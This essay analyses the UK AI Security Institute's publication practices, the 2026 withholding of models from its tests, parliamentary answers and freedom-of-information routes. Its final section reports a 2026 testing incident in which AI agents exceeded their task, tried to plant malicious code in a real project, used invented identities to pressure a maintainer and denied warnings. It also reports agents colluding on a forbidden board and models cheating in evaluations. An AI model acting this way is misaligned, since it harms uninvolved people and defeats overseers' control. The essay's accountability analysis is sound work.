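AISI has always limited what it publishes. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) promised that AISI would release a "select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information, and would keep its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests.

Pooling the results helps AISI keep its access to models, because a developer has less reason to withhold its next model if a bad score will appear only as an unlabelled point on a chart. It also keeps hazardous detail out of the report, since an attacker who reads about Model A does not learn which chatbot to try. AISI sometimes tests a model before release or with different safeguards from those the public gets, so a named score could be unfair and mislead people about the product they use. Pooled results can also show a two-year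 trend, which a report on one model cannot.

However, pooling results takes pressure off the developers who most need it. AISI found that more capable models did not reliably have stronger safeguards, and that the difference came mostly from how much effort and money companies put into their defences. Publicity could change how much a company spends, but a company that invests heavily gets no public credit from the Trends Report, and one that does little can point to the general improvement. The founding paper also promised "publicly accountable evaluations", which is hard to reconcile with results that outsiders cannot connect to a company.

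AISI's record suggests that naming a model in a published report need not end its relationship with the developer. AISI published named results on Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2024, and both companies were still working with it in 2026. This weakens the concern about losing access but doesn't remove it, because developers may tolerate only reports they have seen in advance, or reports on subjects where their models look impressive.

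Naming the tested models would not fix the limits of the tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in May 2024 that evaluations of models cannot establish whether products are safe in real conditions, and that developers can game them, for example by training on the test questions. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported the criticism. Readers could easily treat a named model's score as a safety certificate, which AISI says it does not issue.

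The security case for pooling is weakest for old flaws that a developer has fixed, so AISI could name a model after giving its developer time to repair it. But the arguments for pooling test scores do not justify leaving out figures on AISI's own performance. Without naming a company or describing an attack, AISI could publish how many models it asked to test, how many requests developers refused, how many serious weaknesses it reported and how many of those developers fixed within six months. With so few leading developers, readers might guess who had refused. A target for fixes could also tempt AISI to recommend easy ones. Even so, if the totals showed that a third of the weaknesses remained unfixed, an MP could ask why.

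## Companies that withheld models in 2024 and 2026

In May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit, MPs asked the government to name any developer that refused to let AISI test a model. Ministers did not act on the request. In September 2026, newspapers named Anthropic after it released a powerful model that AISI had not tested.

### What MPs asked for in 2024

Politico later reported that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models before release, despite the companies' voluntary promise at Bletchley. AISI was already testing other models.

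In the final report of its inquiry into the governance of AI, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee recommended that the government list the models AISI had tested, describe the tests and summarise the findings. The committee also wanted the government to say whether developers had changed their models as a result, and whether any had declined to make requested changes. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* quotes the recommendation, which also asked the government to list the models AISI had been unable to access and explain why. If any developer had refused access, the government should "name them and detail their justification for doing so".

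The committee had only press reports to go on, so it wrote "if true" and referred to the "reported agreement" at Bletchley. It also distinguished models that AISI had failed to get from those a developer had refused to hand over. AISI might not get a model because lawyers were still arguing over a contract, or because the developer finished it two days before launch. The committee wanted companies named only for refusals, with their reasons published next to their names.

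Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who then chaired the committee, went further. In the committee's press notice, which Wired-Gov carried as *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, he called for the government to name any developer that did not submit its models, whatever the reason. He also described Bletchley as an agreement that developers "would submit new models" to the institute, which is stronger than the non-binding agreement that Matt Clifford had described to the same committee. The difference affects whether a developer that withheld a model from the institute broke a promise. The companies had promised to work with a group of governments that included Britain and the United States, so a developer that gave its model only to the Americans could say that it was still working with governments on testing.

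The committee said it was concerned because refusals would undermine AISI's mission and its ability to increase public trust in AI. The rest of the report suggests another reason. The committee thought the hardest problem in governing AI was that nobody may be able to find out how a model reaches its answers, and it concluded that governments would have to rely more on testing what models produce. If so, when AISI cannot test a model, the government knows little about it beyond what the developer chooses to disclose.

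Names would also have helped Parliament decide whether to legislate. A summary of the committee's report by Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, quotes the conditions under which the government of the day said it would legislate. One was a lack of confidence that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. A list of refusals would be direct evidence on this point. The committee asked for a quarterly review of whether the conditions had been met, but without at least a count of refusals, MPs would have to take the minister's word that the voluntary system was working.

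### What the government did with the recommendation

This was the committee's last substantive report before the general election, and it addressed its recommendations to whoever won. Computer Weekly asked the technology department whether AISI had tested every model the companies had agreed to provide, and got no response.

SCL reported that the new Labour government promised AISI a legal basis in its reply. The government has not yet provided one. By January 2026 it was also declining to give any "running commentary" on which companies granted early access. Outsiders therefore cannot work out by elimination which ones refuse.

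AISI's access to models improved anyway. Between June and December 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI released at least three models that AISI had tested beforehand. This suggests that the government did not have to name companies to get models from the leading developers. But Politico had just reported the companies' refusals and MPs had called for them to be named, so the companies had reason to expect that further refusals would become public.

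### The model that AISI did not get

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for the general public, has safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights but looser safeguards, and was restricted to vetted users. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of American organisations had access, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners in the United States and abroad.

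The Financial Times first reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 for testing. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) and *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) both covered the story on 9 September and credited the newspaper. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Readers might have inferred the omission from the company's announcement a week earlier, since AISI is not an American organisation.

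The gap was badly timed, because the two models had the strongest cyber capabilities of any Anthropic had released, according to their system card. In one test, Mythos 5.1 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cyber tests had made the company less certain.

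Other outsiders tested Fable 5.1. The research group METR examined how far it could speed up AI research, and contractors tried to break its safeguards. One contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying and did not find a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic chose these testers and reported their results in its own document. AISI could use the public version of Fable 5.1 after its release, but the safeguards would have made it harder to measure what the model could do without them. In its tests of Mythos 5, AISI had used a version without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models.

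When the story broke, the Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", according to Jones. The statement did not confirm or deny that AISI had not tested the model. Jones also reported that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, so at that point the problem seemed limited to Anthropic.

### The White House's request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story.

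*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the responses. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The White House did not answer either outlet. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model, so AISI was more open than the Cabinet Office had been.

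The American official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were safe before partners received the models. A model that is very good at finding software flaws can find them in American government systems, and giving officials time to fix them could justify a short delay. This is a weaker reason for keeping Mythos 5.1 from AISI, because some American organisations already had it and the public had the same model with stronger safeguards. The second reason was that the developers are "American companies", and that the US had done this with every new frontier model. Yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra in the first week of September. Either the US had already finished reviewing Astra, or the official overstated how consistently the US had applied the policy.

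The US government had been taking control of access to models since the summer. In June it barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after the Commerce Department raised concerns that people could bypass the models' safeguards. Two weeks later it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) reported that by mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both developers. These controls did not shut AISI out completely, since it tested Mythos 5.

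It is harder to establish which other models AISI missed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) interpreted the request as covering these three models, but neither company had confirmed this when he published. The table shows what was public by mid-October.

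| Model | Developer | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | None before release on 1 September; AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | AISI tested it in the week of its release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Reportedly covered by the White House's request; not confirmed as withheld |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Reportedly covered by the White House's request; not confirmed as withheld |
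| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Under test on 12 October, according to the minister |

The public record confirms only one model that AISI did not get. For OpenAI, it shows a White House request but no confirmed refusal.

### How access came back

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI models before release. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). According to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the Telegraph attributed the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, and included Google DeepMind among the developers whose unreleased models AISI could test again.

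Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days without access matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, but it probably understates how long the problem lasted. By 11 October, 40 days had passed since Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests. Butcher gave no date for the White House's order, but he wrote that it had prompted Anthropic to restrict that model, which would put the order at the start of September or earlier. In its announcement, Anthropic mentioned coordination with the US government, which fits this sequence, but did not say that anyone had told it to leave AISI out.

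In a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan said the government had spent recent weeks working with the developers and the US government "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. The talks had run from a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland to discussions at the United Nations in New York. He added that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon.

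"Retain" is an odd word because AISI had gone without Mythos 5.1, as its director had acknowledged. An MP who read only Narayan's statement would not learn that. Narayan did not mention OpenAI, Anthropic or the White House's request. The only model he named, Gemini 4 Argon, came from Google, which Politico had not listed among the companies asked to hold models back. The statement was therefore good evidence that AISI was still testing new models, but poor evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing theirs. The word "including" leaves room for their models, and Narayan may have meant them. Because the statement was written, MPs could not question him when he made it, as they could have if he had spoken in the Commons.

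Narayan also did not say whether the US would still review each model first, how long AISI might have to wait, or whether AISI had now received Mythos 5.1. So outsiders cannot tell whether the White House gave up its claim to review models first or just finished its reviews. Britain gained no legal protection against a similar request in future.

AISI and Anthropic continued to cooperate. On 23 October Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside AISI's independent report. Both cover Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions during tests that AISI had run.

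### Should the public know who refuses?

Publicly naming companies that withhold models is one of the few penalties available to a government with no legal power over developers. A company risks little by refusing a test if nobody finds out, but if the refusal is public, customers, investors and MPs can ask about it, and the company has to decide whether it can defend its reasons. Parliament can also use the names to check whether the voluntary system works, which was the government's test for bringing in a law.

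The main objection to naming companies is that developers can respond by cooperating less. Under the committee's version, the government would name companies that broke the Bletchley agreement, so a company that never joined would not be named. A developer that expected to withhold one model in five might leave the agreement and withhold all five. Greg Clark's version avoids this problem by naming every developer that does not submit its models, but it would treat a company that AISI never approached like one that refused. The government could avoid that by saying which models AISI had requested.

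Naming a refused model could also reveal an unreleased product to competitors, but waiting until the developer has launched it easily avoids this.

The events of 2026 provide some evidence in favour of naming companies, but it is limited. The press named Anthropic in early September, and the bad publicity did not end its relationship with AISI. Six weeks later, the two were coordinating publications on an incident that embarrassed them both. But a developer might react differently if the accusation came from an institute with access to its systems rather than from a newspaper. Anthropic could also point to the White House, an excuse that a company acting on its own would not have. And because Anthropic has worked with AISI for more than two years, its reaction is weak evidence of how a developer with weaker ties would respond.

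The episode is also weak evidence that publicity restores access. The White House reversed its decision 17 days after Politico's story, but Narayan was lobbying during the same weeks, and either the story or the lobbying could have led to the reversal.

The 2026 case shows more clearly that naming a company without giving its reason can mislead. For about two weeks, readers knew that Anthropic had not given AISI its model but did not know about the White House's request. On 9 September, Kelly wrote of fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. After 24 September, the withholding looked much more like an American government policy that at least one developer had followed. The committee's 2024 recommendation would have handled this better than a list of names, because the committee also asked for the developer's justification. A company might still have given a vague reason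 or said that it was not free to explain, but even that would have given MPs grounds to ask ministers about Washington, as well as questioning Anthropic.

Shaming a company has little effect when another government makes the decision. To give AISI the model in September, Anthropic would have had to defy the White House, only months after the US had barred foreigners from using its products. Some have proposed giving AISI a legal right of access, which would strengthen Britain's position but could leave a developer with conflicting demands from two governments.

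This gives ministers a better argument for silence than the one about driving companies away. Publicly criticising the White House during the negotiation might have hardened its position, and Narayan did apparently get the access back by working in private. That was a good reason to say little in September, but a weaker one by 12 October, when newspapers had already reported the request and its reversal. Narayan could then have told Parliament, without helping an attacker, that AISI had missed Mythos 5.1 and that the US had asked developers to wait.

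## Parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests

Well before the access dispute of 2026, ministers were declining to tell MPs which models AISI could test. The institute's turn towards security in 2025 may explain this. Peter Kyle announced its new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February that year. Ten days later he wrote to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, to explain it.

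### What changed with the name

In the letter, Kyle (2025) said the name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and he said other DSIT programmes dealt with bias. AISI would get a new team on criminal misuse, in partnership with the Home Office. He had also told it to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country.

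The government played down how much of this was new. In the press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that AISI's work "won't change". He told Parliament in a written statement that these had always been the team's priorities. That is only partly right, because the institute's remit had also covered wider effects on society, as the Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* pointed out. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the newspaper it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for those harms. But AISI did not drop social questions altogether, as its Trends Report ten months later included the survey on people's emotional use of AI.

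Kyle's list of partners included the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He wrote that AISI would "continue" to work with partners across government, so at least some of these links were older than the new name. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* still took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military and security uses of frontier AI. The NCSC may matter more for public access to what AISI knows, because it is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and freedom of information law gives GCHQ's information almost complete protection.

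Kyle's letter announced no change in what AISI would publish, and the record shows no lasting drop in publication. AISI published no test reports on named models in the nine months after it was renamed, but that gap had begun in December 2024, before Kyle's speech, and AISI later published the Trends Report and six more reports on named models. It has also kept releasing free tools for other testers, such as Transect, which helps them follow what an AI agent did during a test. AISI was already withholding its biology results in 2024.

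By February 2024 the institute was already citing security and commercial secrecy as reasons for withholding information, and ministers gave much the same reasons in 2026.

### "Running commentary"

An MP noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3 and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan declined to say in the "running commentary" answer of 14 January 2026, citing commercial and security sensitivities.

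He did not say which reason applied to which company, and neither fits the question very well. The MP had asked about models that were already public, so a yes or no would not have revealed a secret product, a test question or a weakness. For Anthropic, the answer was already public, because seven weeks earlier AISI had published a post about its tests of a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's newest model. Narayan could have referred the MP to that post. On the day he gave this answer, he referred an MP who had asked about the risks of AI to the Trends Report.

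A better argument for refusing every such question is that if ministers confirmed access whenever a developer granted it, their silence about other developers would reveal which ones had refused. But this only works if ministers never answer these questions, and they sometimes do.

In May 2026 an MP asked in the Commons about the government's dealings with Anthropic, and Narayan volunteered that AISI had engaged with the company on Mythos before its deployment. In September a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. AISI published its own results more than two weeks later. In October Narayan named Gemini 4 Argon in a statement while AISI was still testing it. These developers may have agreed to the publicity. A rule that ministers name a model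 only with the developer's consent would be defensible, but ministers have not said that they follow one.

One MP asked whether AISI had assessed Grok, xAI's chatbot, for harms before launch, and Narayan (2026), in *Grok*, refused to say in nearly the same words in February. An MP then asked what information the department held on AISI's assessment, and Narayan (2026), in a second answer titled *Grok*, refused again in March. In May, Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, told the Commons that AISI's pre-release analysis had not stopped Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Narayan replied that the law already made a number of those images illegal, but he neither confirmed nor corrected her assumption that AISI had analysed Grok before its release.

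The table sets out six more answers. In *National Security* (2025), Vallance answered a question from the Lords about the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), the Conservative MP David Reed questioned Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister.

| Answered | Minister | Question | What the minister disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2025 | Vallance | What risk does DeepSeek pose to national security? | AISI tests advanced systems wherever they come from |
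| 8 July 2025 | Clark | Will the government make pre-deployment testing compulsory? | It will bring forward AI legislation |
| 5 March 2026 | Narayan | Is current risk modelling for frontier AI adequate? | AISI works with the national security community and with companies |
| 27 March 2026 | Narayan | How does AISI learn of AI incidents in critical infrastructure? | Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed "a large number" of weaknesses before release |
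| 28 April 2026 | Narayan | What are the merits of requiring independent safety assessments? | AISI has tested over 30 models, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 3 December 2026 | Elmore | Has the UK discussed Anthropic's pause on its next model with the US? | AISI still tests the most capable models before deployment |

Ministers readily give totals, name companies that cooperate, and say in general terms that testing works. In these answers they did not disclose which developers refuse access, what AISI found in a particular model, or how serious they judged a particular risk to be. They often volunteered facts that the MP had not asked for. The answer to the question about infrastructure, for example, included news of fixes at OpenAI and Anthropic. On how AISI learns of incidents, Narayan said only that working with industry allows "information-sharing".

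Ministers do sometimes volunteer bad news. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs in September that AISI was among the organisations whose AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended that summer.

Even a direct answer may not lead to action. Clark promised legislation but did not mention it ten days later when answering the question about statutory powers for AISI. The government had still not introduced the legislation by October 2026.

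Under the Ministerial Code, ministers should refuse Parliament information only when disclosure would be against the public interest, which they should judge in line with the Freedom of Information Act. But nobody outside government checks their judgement. The Speaker does not rule on whether an answer is good enough, so an MP who gets a poor one can only ask again or complain in public. By contrast, a person who requests the same information under the Act can appeal.

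### How a request for a test report would go

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives anyone the right to ask a public authority whether it holds some information and, if so, to receive it. AISI is not a separate authority, so a requester has to write to its department, which is now the Cabinet Office, according to AISI's page on the government website. The United States has its own Freedom of Information Act, and the EU has rules on access to documents.

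If a journalist asked the Cabinet Office for AISI's biology results on OpenAI's o1, officials couldn't plausibly refuse to say whether results exist, because the joint report on o1 states that AISI ran these tests. They would have 20 working days to reply, with extra time if they needed to weigh the public interest. They can refuse a request that would take more than about 24 hours of staff time, which might rule out a request for the reports on all 30 or more models but probably not a request for one.

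Officials then have to release the results, apart from any parts that an exemption covers. If an absolute exemption applies, they can withhold the information without any further test. A qualified exemption also requires a public interest test. Officials can then withhold the information only if the case for secrecy outweighs the case for disclosure, and must release it if the two are equal.

| Section | What it protects | Type |
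|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information from or about security bodies listed in the Act, including MI5, MI6 and GCHQ | Absolute |
| 24 | Other information, where safeguarding national security requires secrecy | Qualified |
| 27 | Relations with other countries, and information they gave in confidence | Qualified |
| 35 | The making of government policy | Qualified |
| 36 | Frank advice and the effective conduct of public affairs | Qualified for government departments |
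| 41 | Information that someone else gave in confidence | Absolute |
| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Qualified |

Section 23 does not require evidence of harm. If the NCSC wrote a paragraph of the report on who might try to make a biological weapon, that paragraph is exempt even if disclosing it would be harmless. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the Home Office are not listed in section 23, so officials would need another exemption to withhold their contributions. They would also need one to withhold most of AISI's own scores, unless the scores were closely connected with a listed body.

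Section 24 is probably the strongest ground for withholding AISI's questions and the model's answers, since some of them might help a person make a weapon. It is weaker for the overall scores, because OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and an attacker today has access to much better models. A Cabinet minister can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive evidence that section 23 or 24 applies, and the requester can challenge the certificate only before a tribunal. Even with a certificate, officials still have to apply the public interest test under section 24.

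AISI tested o1 alongside the US institute, so officials would also consider section 27. If the public interest favoured secrecy, they could withhold information that the US had supplied in confidence or that would probably damage relations with Washington if released. The US institute published its own biology results, which makes it harder to argue that releasing AISI's scores would damage relations. The exemption would be much easier to justify for emails about the White House's 2026 request.

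Officials can't apply sections 35 and 36 to the same information. They might use section 35 if the results had informed work on the promised AI legislation. But once the government has made a policy decision, section 35 no longer protects the statistics behind it, and test scores are arguably statistics. Section 36 usually depends on a minister's reasonable opinion that disclosure would inhibit frank advice or otherwise harm the conduct of public affairs. A minister could cite the risk of losing voluntary access, though AISI's published reports on Anthropic and OpenAI models weaken that argument.

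Section 41 covers only information that the department obtained from someone else, and only if releasing it would let that person sue successfully for breach of confidence. Technical details that OpenAI supplied about o1 could qualify. The exemption is harder to apply to the scores, because AISI produced them. A confidentiality clause in the access agreement would not be enough on its own for the exemption to apply. The exemption is absolute, but a court hearing a breach of confidence claim would ask whether the public interest justified the disclosure, so officials have to consider this too.

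That leaves section 43, under which officials would need to show that disclosure would reveal a trade secret or probably harm someone's commercial interests. OpenAI could lose customers over a bad score for a current product, but this is less likely for a model from 2024.

The Cabinet Office would probably withhold most of the report. The journalist would be most likely to get the overall scores, perhaps only after an appeal.

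A requester who wants to appeal first asks the department to review its own decision. The requester can then complain, free of charge, to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator. Unlike an MP who asks a written question, the Commissioner can demand to see the withheld report. The Commissioner then issues a binding decision, which either side can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal and after that, on a point of law, to the Upper Tribunal. A department that defies the Commissioner's decision risks proceedings for contempt of court. A Cabinet minister can override the decision in some cases, but the courts have made such vetoes difficult to defend.

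### Requests people have made

Few freedom of information requests about AISI are easy to find, and none of those is for a test report. Departments don't have to publish every reply, so someone may have requested one without the reply being published.

Two requests from 2024 concern an invitation-only conference on AI safety that AISI was organising in San Francisco. On 20 September, a requester asked how AISI had chosen the guests, how much public money would pay for their travel, and what the budget was. DSIT's *Response* (2024) came a week later and disclosed part of the information. The requester replied the next day that it had not fully answered the question about choosing guests, among other things. DSIT disclosed the information on 7 October, according to its *FOI2024-00441* (2024). This was 17 days after the first request, though the question was an easy one to answer.

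Complaints about how DSIT handled requests on other subjects give a better idea of how a request for test results might go. In one case, DSIT used section 24 to withhold information connected with the 2024 general election. *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), records that the Commissioner rejected the complaint but that DSIT released some of the information during the investigation, so a complaint can be worth making even if it fails.

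The Commissioner also backed DSIT's use of sections 36 and 43 to withhold information about ministers' meetings with Amazon over an £8 billion investment (ICO, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)*, 2025). That decision is discouraging for anyone who wants AISI's correspondence with developers, but it is less relevant to test scores, which are not records of a negotiation. In another case, DSIT did not reply within 20 working days, and the Commissioner gave it 30 more calendar days (ICO, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026). With delays like this, a newer model could easily replace the one a journalist wants to report on before any results arrive.

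A department can also refuse to confirm or deny that it holds information if doing either would cause harm. Narayan did much the same when the MP asked what DSIT held on Grok. The tax authority, HMRC, refused in this way in a case about its use of generative AI, after first confirming that it held the information. The Commissioner accepted the refusal, but a tribunal rejected it, according to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools*. The tribunal found that HMRC could not take back its confirmation and had given no evidence that confirming or denying would increase the risk of fraud.

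First-tier rulings do not bind later tribunals, and AISI's tests raise security concerns that HMRC's software does not. The reasoning in the HMRC ruling would most help someone asking about GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, because the government has confirmed that AISI tested them. It has not confirmed whether AISI tested Grok, so the Cabinet Office could still refuse to say whether AISI holds an assessment of it. If the requester complained, the department would have to justify that refusal to the Commissioner.

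## How the UK institute reported its own testing incident in 2026

AISI had a testing accident from 25 to 28 July 2026, when AI agents in one of its cyber tests took action against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. AISI's *Incident Report*, published within a week, named the two models involved, counted their actions and admitted several mistakes by the institute. It disclosed far more about the accident than ministers usually tell MPs about AISI's work.

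The agents had to solve a hacking challenge on one of two simulated networks, and AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

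AISI wrote that the overwhelming majority of the runs went as intended. That is true of all 122 runs taken together, but the results differed greatly between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine bad runs were among Mythos 5's 43, a rate of about one in five.

### Who learned of it and when

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff soon found the malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. Later that day, AISI cut off all users' access to the models and briefed the authorities, including the NCSC, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, which draws on AISI's 35-page technical report.

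| Who learned of it | When | Days after detection |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC and other authorities | 28 July | 0 |
| GitHub and the users the agents had dealt with | By 4 August | 7 or fewer |
| The public | 4 August | 7 |
| Parliament, in a written statement | 7 September | 41 |
| MPs, at a hearing with AISI's director as a scheduled witness | 13 October | 77 |

AISI reported the incident within a week, which is quick given that it embarrassed both AISI and two companies it depends on for access. AISI did not say in its post when it told ministers or the developers. Parliament had to wait mostly because the Commons does not normally sit in August, but MPs could read AISI's public report.

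AISI took longer to notice the problem than to stop it. The agents had been acting outside the test since 25 July, but AISI had no system built to watch them as they worked, so the alert came from general security monitoring. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced a diagram from the technical report that traces the worst case over 34.5 hours. In that case, a member of the public spotted the malware and posted a warning, and the agent then used two accounts to deny it. Since AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert, that person may well have noticed before AISI did.

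### What AISI admitted and what it left out

AISI attributed the behaviour partly to the agent's persistence and partly to AISI's own choices. In some runs, the institute had misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the challenge by the intended route. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed this instruction. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". AISI also conceded that in several cases the agents had come close to succeeding before vigilant people stopped them.

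These admissions are useful but leave a question about the days before the test. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had reached the internet during a cyber test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). AISI reported in a post the same day that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Four days later, agents in AISI's test began acting against real people over the internet connection AISI had given them.

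AISI could have postponed this evaluation, although four days is not long to redesign one and cheating in a test is much milder than attacking a stranger. Its post does not cover whether anyone considered postponing it, who had approved the internet access, or when they had last reviewed that decision. AISI wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour this severe, but Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" once he knew that the agents had open internet access and no cyber filters.

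The post said that a member of the public had opened the suspicious code in a secure, isolated environment, but it also left out that the agent briefly had access to that environment. The diagram in the technical report includes this detail. AISI was not hiding it, since it referred readers to the technical report for actions with a limited real-world effect.

### Who investigated

AISI ran the test, investigated what went wrong and wrote the report. Nobody had powers over AISI comparable to those the Air Accidents Investigation Branch has when an airliner crashes in Britain. The branch belongs to the Department for Transport but works independently, and its inspectors decide what to examine. The law lets them take evidence and question witnesses, and anyone who receives one of their safety recommendations has 90 days to report what action they are taking or considering. Cockpit recordings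 mostly stay confidential, but the inspectors hear them.

AISI planned an outside review by the research group METR. In August it was still working out the scope with METR, so the body under review had a say in what the reviewers would examine. AISI was still sharing transcripts with METR in late October, when it published a second investigation of its own.

OpenAI, a private company, got an outside report faster than AISI did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared 36 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, while AISI's second investigation came out 80 days after its incident became public. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the OpenAI incident. They spent six days on site, unpaid, and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages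 on a board they were not supposed to have, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

The outside report seems to have been worthwhile. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's own report mostly confirmed what people already knew, and that METR's was far more alarming. That is one commentator's view, and AISI's first report was probably more self-critical than OpenAI's. But METR could investigate OpenAI only because OpenAI let it, and its review of AISI likewise depended on AISI's permission.

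In its second investigation, AISI examined how far the agent understood that its targets were real, a question it had left open in August. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the agent in a simulation from just before the attack. They edited its summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked every time, even though it generally acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

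The researchers were concerned that the model had ignored the instruction at all. The same figures also suggest that a plain prohibition would have prevented most such attacks, so AISI's failure to include one looks more serious than it did in August. The evidence is indirect because operators would normally put a ban in the original instructions, not in the agent's own notes.

Anthropic and AISI each found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were in a test. AISI looks better if the model was to blame, and Anthropic looks better if the test was badly designed, so each has some reason to correct the other, but neither has much reason to question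 whether AISI should be testing models this way at all.

### Whether an outsider could check the account

Outsiders could check only parts of the institute's account. A small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the full transcripts, and a larger group could read redacted ones. The public got selected excerpts, with placeholders for the names of people and accounts. AISI and GitHub also removed what the agent had left online, which outsiders could otherwise have inspected as evidence. They had good reasons to remove it, since malicious code should not stay on a public site and the maintainer had never agreed to be part of a test.

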